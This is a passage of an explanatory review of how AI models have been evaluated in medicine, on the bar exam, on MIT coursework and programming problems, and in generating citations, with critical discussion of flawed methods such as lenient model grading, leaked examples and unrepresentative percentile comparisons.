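Doctors tended to do better than chatbots on harder questions. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients judged replies to messages from people with cancer. The panel rated the chatbot's and physicians' replies about equally complete and trustworthy on general education. On medical decisions, it rated 45% of the physicians' replies mostly or fully complete, compared with 15% of the chatbot's. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, health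 professionals sent in difficult questions about drug treatment, and evaluators found factual errors three to eight times as often in ChatGPT's answers as in physicians' answers.

Newer models do well on the kind of test used in 2023. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, from October 2026, assessors rated replies to health questions posted on Reddit in ten areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro received over 90% approval in nine areas and GPT-5 in seven. Replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians received at least 45% disapproval in nine. The models' lead is convincing, but the comparison still has the weakness it had then, because a forum reply is a poor measure of what a doctor can do.

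### Chatbot drafts in doctors' inboxes

Ayers and colleagues had suggested that chatbots could save clinicians time by drafting replies. UC San Diego Health was among the first to try this, using a tool that Epic, a large American medical software company, had built into the health system's patient records. Christopher Longhurst, chief medical officer of UC San Diego Health, co-wrote both the Reddit study and the evaluation that followed.

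Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, recruited 52 primary care doctors in the summer of 2023. They randomly chose 25 to receive GPT-4 drafts immediately, while the other 27 waited three weeks. Another 70 doctors who had not volunteered were a second comparison group. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with a 21.8% increase in the time doctors spent reading before they began to answer and a 17.9% increase in the length of their replies. The time spent writing fell by 5.9%, but this could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise).

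The drafts did not save time as expected. Doctors had to read the draft as well as the patient's message, which added only a few seconds per message, and they often rewrote the draft. Some liked the drafts anyway. One said the empathetic tone made them feel better about sending the message, while another found the drafts "too nice and wordy".

Hu and colleagues report that 162 clinicians at Stanford used about 20% of the drafts they received. The clinicians saved no time, but their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell. The study compared clinicians before and during the pilot, so something other than the drafts may have contributed to these improvements. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 2025 study at a hospital where staff did not work in English, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. They wrote faster but read more slowly, so they saved no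 time overall. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, from 2026, covers 35 studies of drafted replies and finds low use in live pilots, editing of nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings.

These pilots mostly used GPT-4, and current models write better drafts. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. On a five-point scale, Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, while drafts from the hospital's own systems averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the higher-rated drafts to need less editing, but the researchers did not time any editing. The time that the San Diego doctors lost had gone to reading.

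Safety depends on whether the doctor catches a bad draft. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) examined this in *The effect of using a large language model*, a simulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios with questions from imaginary cancer patients, an oncologist edited them, and GPT-4 drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered a set of messages on their own and later edited GPT-4's drafts.

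In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the oncologists judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm if the patient received it unedited, and in one (0.6%) that it posed a risk of death. Most of these drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it. The percentages are shares of assessments rather than drafts because two doctors assessed some drafts. In 77% of assessments, the oncologists still thought the draft made them more efficient.

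The doctors' edited replies were much more like the model's drafts than like the replies doctors wrote unaided. Unaided replies averaged 34 words, edited replies 160 and drafts 169. Agreement between doctors on clinical content rose from 0.10 for unaided replies to 0.52 for edited ones, where 1 would be perfect. More consistent replies may be an improvement, but the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in for an examination. Chen and colleagues concluded that doctors may adopt the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own, which would make a doctor's review a weaker safeguard than it seems.

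### Patients who ask a chatbot themselves

Many people ask a chatbot instead of a doctor. To find out whether this helps, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They preregistered the part with human participants, publishing its design and analysis plan in advance, and later added tests of the models alone.

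Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student developing a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose what to do and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

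The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, which chatbot users did in fewer than 44.2% of cases. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

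The transcripts show how conversations failed to make use of the models' knowledge. People often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never supplied more. Doctors learn to ask about what patients do not think to mention, but these chatbots did not do so reliably. They were also sensitive to small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

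Even when a model suggested the right condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models' limits explain some of the participants' wrong decisions about what to do, since even when given the full scenario, the models were right only 56% of the time on average.

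Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. The models usually passed exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% on conditions where participants' success rates were below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

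The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. The study ran between August and October 2024, with models that are now well behind the best. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but could not say whether their users would do better. The team went further in its web summary, writing that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports that advice for naming conditions, at least for the three models tested, but it found no difference in how well people decided what to do.

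A chatbot that asks good questions might overcome some of these difficulties. Microsoft's MAI-DxO asks for the information it needs, but a program with the full case record answered its questions. The Oxford results give little reason to assume that real patients would answer as well.

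## GPT-4's ranking on the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which nearly all American states require for practising law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the score "around the top 10% of test takers". This became perhaps the best-known claim about the model. The medical studies had mostly tested whether a chatbot could pass an exam, whereas a rank also depends on who else took it.

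### The exam and its scoring

Many states use the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which takes 12 hours over two days in February or July. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) coordinates it.

| Part | Task | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Examination | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 |
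| Multistate Performance Test | 2 legal documents to write from supplied materials | 3 hours | 80 |

The pass mark ranges from 260 to 273 points out of 400, depending on the state. The individual parts generally have no minimum score, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. States grade the written answers themselves. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, the written scores are scaled to the multiple-choice scores, which gives the two halves about the same average and spread.

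### How GPT-4 scored 297

The result came from the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito and two colleagues at Casetext, a legal software company. Casetext had an interest in the outcome because it had just launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4 (LawNext, 2023). In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), Bommarito and Katz had found that a GPT-3.5 model answered at most 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They predicted that a model would pass that part within 18 months, and GPT-4 passed it in less than three months.

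In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 an official multiple-choice practice exam three times for each combination of prompt and settings. It averaged 75.7%, compared with 68% for human test takers and 49.2% for ChatGPT. GPT-4 beat the human average in five of the seven subjects but not in torts or constitutional law. OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data and found none of the questions, but outsiders could not repeat the check.

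The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. The team entered each subquestion separately because GPT-4 gave more detailed answers that way. A law professor and a practising attorney on the team then discussed the answers and agreed on the marks, using sample answers published by state bars as a guide. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts, where 4 generally counts as a pass.

GPT-4's total score was 297, made up of 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance test, though OpenAI reported 298. The written points are 70% of the maximum, the same proportion as 4.2 out of 6, so the team apparently skipped the scaling that the real exam uses. This method converts a bare pass of 4 into 133 out of 200, close to 135, which is half the usual pass mark of 270. The method therefore seems reasonable for deciding whether GPT-4 passed, but less so for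 ranking it against people.

The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the exam. Illinois used to publish them for its own, similar exam, and the team used the chart for February 2019. On that chart a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 scored slightly below 300. The team's draft paper mentioned the ranking only in a footnote, which described the score as "approaching the 90th percentile". OpenAI placed GPT-4 "in the top 10%" and gave no source for the bar exam percentile.

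Illinois Tech, Katz's university, went much further in its press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), which presented the result as proof that AI could "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". The team had tested exam answers, and their paper recommended keeping a person involved in any legal use.

### The same score against four groups

Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the ranking in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). Martínez first assumed the reported score of 298 was correct and changed only the group of test-takers it was compared with.

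| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam, and repeaters tend to score much lower. The midpoint was about 264 points on the February 2019 chart and about 282 on a July chart. GPT-4's score falls from about the 90th percentile to the 68th when it is compared with July candidates' scores.

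July candidates also include repeaters, about 23% of them nationally. No one publishes the full range of scores for first-time candidates, so Martínez estimated it by assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The average first-time multiple-choice score is 143.8. Because examiners scale the written half to match, he doubled this to get an average total of 287.6. He then estimated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate:

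σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*

Here *x* is the pass mark, μ is the average and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the share of candidates who failed. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4 scored 10.4 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 62nd percentile.

For the last comparison, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. In his model, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore beats (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%, of those who pass. His abstract gives 48%, the figure in his tables for a score of 300.

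The 15th percentile for the written parts is less reliable. Martínez calculated it after excluding everyone who scored below 135 on those parts, half the pass mark. But some of those people would have passed because of a high multiple-choice score. Including them would probably raise GPT-4's percentile somewhat, though it would still be low.

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as preferring to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare it with lawyers. First-time candidates are the better choice for judging exam performance, because a comparison with only those who passed leaves out everyone who failed. Even a ranking among those who passed is a poor measure of who would make the better lawyer, since candidates have little reason to score far above the pass mark, as Martínez points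 out.

The estimates for July and first-time candidates come from different data but are only six points apart. GPT-4 therefore probably did better than about six or seven in ten ordinary candidates, if its essay marks were right. Martínez also found that GPT-3.5 ranked at about the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates, not the 10th as OpenAI had reported, so the improvement between the two models was still very large.

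Katz and Bommarito defended the 90th percentile when Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) covered the dispute. They called the figure conservative because they had set aside GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither point justifies comparing GPT-4 with February candidates. The July chart that Martínez used, from 2018, also predates the pandemic, and it puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile. The published version by Katz and colleagues keeps the score of 297, gives no overall percentile in its main text and lists Martínez's paper among its references.

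### Doubts about the essay marks

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times with prompts similar to the original team's and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. The original score was therefore sound for the prompts that the team used. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, but changing the prompt did. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when he only asked it to answer each question and 79.5% when he gave it worked examples. Those scores are at about the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice test.

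The essay marks are harder to trust because the grading differed from the official procedure in three ways:

- Official graders have detailed guidance for each question, listing the issues that an answer should cover. Katz and colleagues relied on sample answers from Maryland, which the state's examiners describe as successful but not necessarily average or perfect. The marks those answers received are unknown.
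- Official graders receive training in marking this exam. The two authors were legal experts but did not report any such training.
- Official graders mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them and compare their marks until they are consistent. The two authors did not initially grade blind.

Katz and colleagues asked other lawyers to review selected answers, and those lawyers gave marks that were at least as high. But Martínez found no sign that these reviewers had official guidance or training either. The team acknowledged that it could not reproduce the official process, and it published all the answers so that readers could judge them.

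These problems hardly weaken the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. Its average written mark would have to fall from 4.2 to about 3.4 to bring the total below 270, and Martínez agreed that only wildly inaccurate grading could change the result. The ranking is much more sensitive to grading errors. Martínez calculated that losing nine points on the written half, which is only about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale under the team's conversion, would move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates.

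Martínez also doubted the bar marks because OpenAI reported the same 54th percentile for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test. GPT-4 also did no better than GPT-3.5 on two school exams in English. These exams do not test legal analysis, so the results cannot show that the bar marks were too high. However, the results make a large improvement in essay writing more surprising and strengthen the case for blind grading.

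### ChatGPT among law students

A team at the University of Minnesota had already shown how to grade a model's exam essays blind. *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in January 2023, two months before GPT-4's release, reported ChatGPT's results on four of the law school's final exams. One author generated the answers with the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT, using standard prompts. The other three graded the essays mixed in with their students' papers, without knowing which were ChatGPT's. The tax exam was entirely multiple choice, so it did not need blind grading.

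| Course | ChatGPT's grade | Place in class |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional law | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee benefits | B− | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | C− | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | C− | 75th of 75 |

ChatGPT averaged a C+, which would earn a student credit but also put them on academic probation. Its essays ranked at the 17th percentile on average and its multiple-choice answers at the 7th. On the tax exam, it got 8 of 29 mathematical questions right, about what guessing would produce.

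The professors' comments are more informative than the grades alone. ChatGPT usually stated legal rules correctly and wrote clearly, but it often failed to apply the rules to the facts. One constitutional law question asked students to find the legal issues in a story, and ChatGPT clearly identified one of five. On some other questions it matched or beat the class average.

This design avoided the main problems with the bar exam ranking. The comparison group was a class that had answered the same questions, so the team did not need a percentile chart from another exam. The professors also held ChatGPT and their students to the same standards. Blinding may not have been perfect, because ChatGPT's essays had no typing errors and the team thought they might look suspiciously polished for a timed exam.

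The low rankings also reflect a strong comparison group. Ninety-nine percent of the school's 2022 graduates passed the bar exam on their first attempt, so a student near the bottom of a Minnesota class could still be close to the average bar candidate. The study covered only four courses at one school and tested GPT-3.5, so its results cannot be used to correct GPT-4's essay marks. But Martínez cites a later study in which GPT-4 performed below average on law school exams.

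### What a bar score predicts about legal work

A bar exam tests some of what lawyers need, including whether they know general legal rules and can apply them to a set of facts. The performance test resembles a junior lawyer's assignment. But the UBE does not test the law of any particular state, and half the marks come from multiple-choice questions, which look little like legal practice. The exam also gives candidates the relevant facts, as the medical exam does, while lawyers often have to find them.

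Later tests are closer to legal work. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), early legal benchmarks mostly compared a model's answers with fixed targets, while in newer ones experts assess longer pieces of work. Some experts use a rubric, a list of things that a good answer must contain, and others choose the better of two answers, but the field has not settled on one method.

Models now do well on the older kind of test, such as LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. As of 1 October 2026, the top three models scored between 88.3% and 88.6%, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, which is too close to help a law firm choose between them.

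Current models also do well in blind comparisons with experts. In a Stanford study described in Toohey's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (2026), 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Their preferences don't establish that the AI answers were accurate, but they also marked those answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than the human answers, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*. ChatGPT's place near the bottom of the Minnesota classes therefore doesn't show what current models can do. The Stanford result is strong evidence that they can explain contract law, though it does not test whether they can handle a client's case.

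Legal research is a more demanding test because the model has to find its own sources. *Thomson* (2026) describes Legal Research Bench, in which models have up to three hours per question to search case law and the web. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed an average of about nine required points for each answer. A model gets credit only if it includes every point, because a partly correct legal answer can sound convincing while leaving out something critical. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each of nine points right, and the chances were independent, it would pass only 63% of the questions, a gap that an exam with partial credit can hide.

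People who cannot afford a lawyer may need help finding local services as well as understanding the law. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported on a test of 23 models by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures. The models were better at explaining the law than at directing users to local services, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria. A high bar exam score would be a reasonable sign that a model can explain the law, but the exam does not test whether it can find local services.

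## The withdrawn claim that GPT-4 could master MIT's curriculum

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 had correctly answered every question in a test drawn from MIT's degree courses in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). Within two days, three MIT undergraduates showed that the test had helped GPT-4 reach the answers. Iddo Drori of Boston University, who had posted the preprint, withdrew it nine days after it appeared.

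### How GPT-4 reached 100%

The team collected problem sets and exams, with their solutions, from 30 courses. The paper describes 4,550 questions, but its course tables show that this figure counts each part of a question separately. There were 1,680 whole questions. For the main test, the team randomly selected 288 items that did not depend on images.

The researchers then combined several ways of prompting GPT-4. They showed it worked examples, asked it to reason step by step, had it criticise and revise its own answers, and told it to answer as an expert in the subject. GPT-4 also graded each answer by comparing it with the recorded solution.

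| Method | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 90% |
| With worked examples | 93% |
| With step-by-step reasoning as well | 95% |
| With self-criticism as well | 97% |
| With expert roles as well | 100% |

Social media posts summarized this as "GPT-4 scores 100% on MIT EECS Curriculum". The paper's appendix contradicts that summary. Without the extra methods, GPT-4 scored 88% on 3,825 items from across the courses, and only 74% in signal processing.

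### Impossible questions and leaked answers

Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, the three undergraduates, came across the paper on the morning of 16 June. By their account, they doubted its method within an hour and its data within two hours. The Chinese technology site 新智元 summarized their critique in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!* (2023), which reproduces many of the details and some of the code.

The perfect score was a warning sign, because at least ten of the 288 items lacked the information needed to answer them. One was a variation on "problem 2" that did not include problem 2. Another required a live computer terminal, which GPT-4 did not have. A few items were not questions. These faulty items made up about 4% of the test, so a legitimate score could hardly have exceeded 96%. The students also found 14 items that were exact or near-exact duplicates of others.

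The worked examples also leaked answers. To choose them, the team converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then put three of the most similar questions from the collection in the prompt with their solutions. This is a fair way to help a model if the examples differ enough from the question, but many were nearly identical to it and some matched it word for word.

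The students measured the problem with a short script. For each example, the script found the longest run of characters shared with the test question and divided its length by the length of the shorter text. A result of 1 means one text contains all of the other, and many examples scored close to 1. Splitting 1,680 questions into 4,550 parts probably increased the overlap, since parts of the same question often share most of their wording.

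Leaked examples cannot explain most of the score, however. GPT-4 scored 90% before the team added any, and adding them raised the score by only three points.

### Retrying until the grader approves

The jump to 100% depended on repeated attempts. In the code that 新智元 reproduces, GPT-4 answered in the role of three different experts. In each role, it could try three prompts. If the grader rejected all three answers, it could go through up to two rounds of criticism and revision. This allowed up to 15 graded attempts at each question.

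The grader compared GPT-4's answer with the recorded solution, and the result determined whether GPT-4 tried again. One follow-up prompt asked for feedback on "the following incorrect answer", which revealed to GPT-4 that it had been wrong. The students compared this process to someone with the answer sheet telling a student after each attempt whether to try again.

Two invented examples show how much this can raise a score. If a model makes a fresh random guess each time at a multiple-choice question with four options, its chance of being right at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (3/4)^*k*. Now suppose a test has 100 questions with free-text answers. The model always gets 60 right and the other 40 wrong, but the grader accepts one wrong answer in five. After *k* attempts, the expected score is 100 − 40 × (4/5)^*k*.

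| Attempts allowed | Pure guessing, four options | 60 known answers, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 68% |
| 2 | 44% | 74% |
| 5 | 76% | 87% |
| 15 | 99% | 99% |

Both scores approach 100% although neither model has learned anything. The example assumes that attempts are independent, but real models and graders tend to repeat their mistakes, so an actual score would rise more slowly. About 16% of the MIT test was multiple choice, where a few retries are especially helpful.

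In slides from February 2023, before GPT-4 came out, Drori (2023) argued that language models should have at least the same ways of learning as people, including several attempts with self-correction. That is reasonable if the model finds its own errors, as a student can when checking work before handing it in, but the MIT test used the recorded solution for part of the checking. Drori also wrote in the slides that ChatGPT solved "only" a third of the MIT curriculum and that the team's methods solved all of it. If the methods could already raise a weaker model's score to 100%, a perfect score for GPT-4 was weak evidence of GPT-4's own ability.

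### GPT-4 as its own grader

The first score of 90% needs a different explanation, because GPT-4 was supposed to have had neither examples nor retries at that stage. Chowdhuri and colleagues reran this part of the test and graded the answers by hand, with help from volunteers who had PhD-level expertise. They marked about 58% of the first 96 answers correct and 32% incorrect. The rest were mostly correct or belonged to invalid questions. These grades were provisional, and a sample of 96 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, but the gap from 90% is far larger.

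Lenient grading is the most likely cause. A model that misunderstands a question when answering it may misunderstand it again when grading, even when given the solution. The paper's results by answer type also suggest lenient grading. GPT-4 scored 91% on open-ended answers and 81% on multiple choice, although guessing helps only with multiple choice. A grader has little room to be lenient when the answer is a single letter. GPT-4 also received 89% on 147 items whose solutions were images, which a text-only model could not check directly.

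A coding error complicates the comparison. According to 新智元, the program swapped the exam question and the expert's name in its simplest prompt, so GPT-4 was told that it was the exam question and then asked to answer the name of an expert. This could have produced confused answers, but it would be an unlikely reason for a higher score.

Using a model as a grader can be reasonable because it is fast and cheap, but the students advised comparing its grades with human ones on at least a random sample of answers. A later study of university courses, *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), combined automatic grading of the models' answers with manual grading by the teaching staff who had written the open-ended questions.

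### Permission, withdrawal and the released data

In a statement published on 24 June, three of the paper's authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, accused Drori of posting it "without the consent of many of his co-authors" and despite warnings about problems that needed correcting (quoted in Wccftech's *no chatgpt 4 cant get an mit degree*, 2023). According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), a summary of reporting by the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Solar-Lezama also said that MIT's instructors had not given permission to use their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had.

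Drori withdrew the paper the same day. The notice gives only one reason, that the team "did not receive permission to release the data" or the model trained on it. It does not mention that the perfect score was unsound.

The students could expose the errors in two days because the test questions, worked examples and code were online. If the team had kept this material private, as the permission problem required, outsiders would have had only the published percentages. Researchers with restricted data can allow this kind of check by giving independent reviewers access before announcing a result. This preprint had spread widely on social media before any outside review. The students asked readers to hold the supervising authors responsible, not the undergraduates who had worked on the paper.

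### Old and new programming problems

Answers can also leak through contamination of the training data. In an early demonstration in March 2023, the software engineer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest website, but none of ten recent ones.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed this result in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, and ran a check of their own. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. The model regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September of that year but none from after 12 September. When they gave it the title of a problem, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

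Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, even with a sample of only twenty problems. If GPT-4 had been equally good at old and new problems, the probability that its ten successes would all be on the ten old ones would have been 1 in 184,756. The size of the difference is much less certain, because with only ten problems of each kind, the true success rates could be as low as about 70% for old problems and as high as about 30% for new ones.

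The cause is also debatable. Codeforces problems labelled easy may have become harder over the years, which would lower GPT-4's score on recent ones even if it had memorised nothing. The second check makes this less likely, because difficulty should not change sharply within a week, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not report how many problems they tried. The contest link shows that GPT-4 had memorised something about that problem, though not necessarily its solution. GPT-4 may also have learned general techniques from older contests that did not help with newer problems.

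*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), a larger study that autumn, strengthened the case for contamination. It examined GPT models' results on Codeforces and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Success rates varied significantly with a problem's release date and with how often it appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A gradual rise in the problems' difficulty would not by itself explain the link with GitHub, although easy problems may also appear there more often.

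GPT-4 may still have been able to solve problems it had not seen. Microsoft researchers reported roughly human-level results on 100 problems posted after October 2022 to LeetCode, a practice site for job interviews, though new questions there can closely resemble old ones. OpenAI's official Codeforces test also used recent problems, so memorised solutions did not inflate GPT-4's score, which was very low.

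For its other exams, OpenAI checked for contamination by searching the training data for exact matches to three random 50-character strings from each question. AI Snake Oil objected that this would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers. Comparing embeddings could catch more of these, but someone would still have to choose a similarity threshold. For most exams, there was no way to repeat the Codeforces comparison, because the questions could not easily be sorted by date.

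### Mathematical ability in late 2026

The professors' statement ended with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." This went further than the students' critique, which showed that the paper had not established GPT-4's ability. 新智元 noted that Chowdhuri did not rule out that a language model could pass MIT's courses. Even the provisional 58% was a substantial score on university mathematics and engineering for a model given no examples and only one attempt.

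MIT now assumes much of what the preprint failed to prove. In August 2026, a university committee on AI in teaching concluded that current systems can produce "credible solutions" to almost any written assignment in its undergraduate curriculum, including proofs, science problems and programming (MIT, 2026). Out of concern, the committee recommended oral exams and other assessments that are harder to complete with AI. It based its conclusion on broad consultation rather than a scored test like the one in the preprint.

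Research mathematics provides much stronger evidence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

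A Lean-checked proof of a previously unsolved problem avoids the weaknesses of the MIT test, even if the model made thousands of attempts. There was no known solution to leak, and an argument can't pass the Lean checker just by sounding convincing. Retrying until a proof passes is therefore legitimate. The MIT test allowed retries until GPT-4 graded an answer as correct, so a wrong answer could earn a point.

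## Invented references in science and law

An invented reference is easier to prove than a badly graded essay, because a reference either exists or doesn't. ChatGPT's users noticed the problem almost immediately. In a forum post preserved in the AI Incident Database as *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references* (2022), a user described asking for sources on the mathematics of lists. In January 2023, The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, published a conversation in which ChatGPT had cited a study that did not exist. When challenged, ChatGPT apologised and said that its knowledge ended in 2021, which does not explain an invented study. Students were soon asking librarians to find such sources, and Maggie Hicks's *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant* quotes one librarian who called them "word salad".

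Without a search tool, a language model produces references as it produces any other text, by predicting likely words. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* describes the result as a guess at what a suitable reference might look like. Such false output is commonly called a hallucination, although researchers and companies define the word differently.

One transcript proved that the fault existed, but researchers had to count to find out how common it was.

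### Two counts from April 2023

*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) examined the references in 30 short medical papers written by GPT-3.5. The model was asked for at least three references per paper from Medline, a database of medical research, with each one's identification number. Two researchers independently searched Medline, Google Scholar and a directory of open-access journals for all 115 references. Of these, 47% did not exist, 46% existed but contained a mistake, and 7% were fully correct.

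The 7% figure is low partly because the test was strict. A wrong identification number was enough to fail a reference, and ChatGPT got 93% of these numbers wrong. But 64% of the references also had the wrong volume, so at most 36% could have been fully correct even if identification numbers didn't count.

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write papers like those of first-year American students on the same 42 topics, from Stonehenge to Brexit. They counted a cited work as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched an actual publication, even if the journal was wrong. Before calling an article invented, they also checked the journal issue where it should have appeared.

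| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References | 222 | 414 |
| Invented | 55% | 18% |
| Real references with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |
| Share of all references that were real and free of such errors | about 26% | about 62% |
| Invented references per paper | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published counts. GPT-4 invented references at a third of GPT-3.5's rate, but it cited nearly twice as many works, so the number of invented references per paper fell by less than half. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters they cited. Nearly all the invented articles named a real journal, which made them hard to spot by eye.

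Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier studies that found errors in 4% to 48% of the references in published papers by human authors. GPT-4 made errors in 24% of its references to real works, which is within that range. Its references to works that did not exist were the more serious problem.

### Mata v. Avianca

On 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam result, lawyers for Roberto Mata cited invented cases in a filing to a federal court in New York. Mata was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched the response with ChatGPT. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it without checking the cases.

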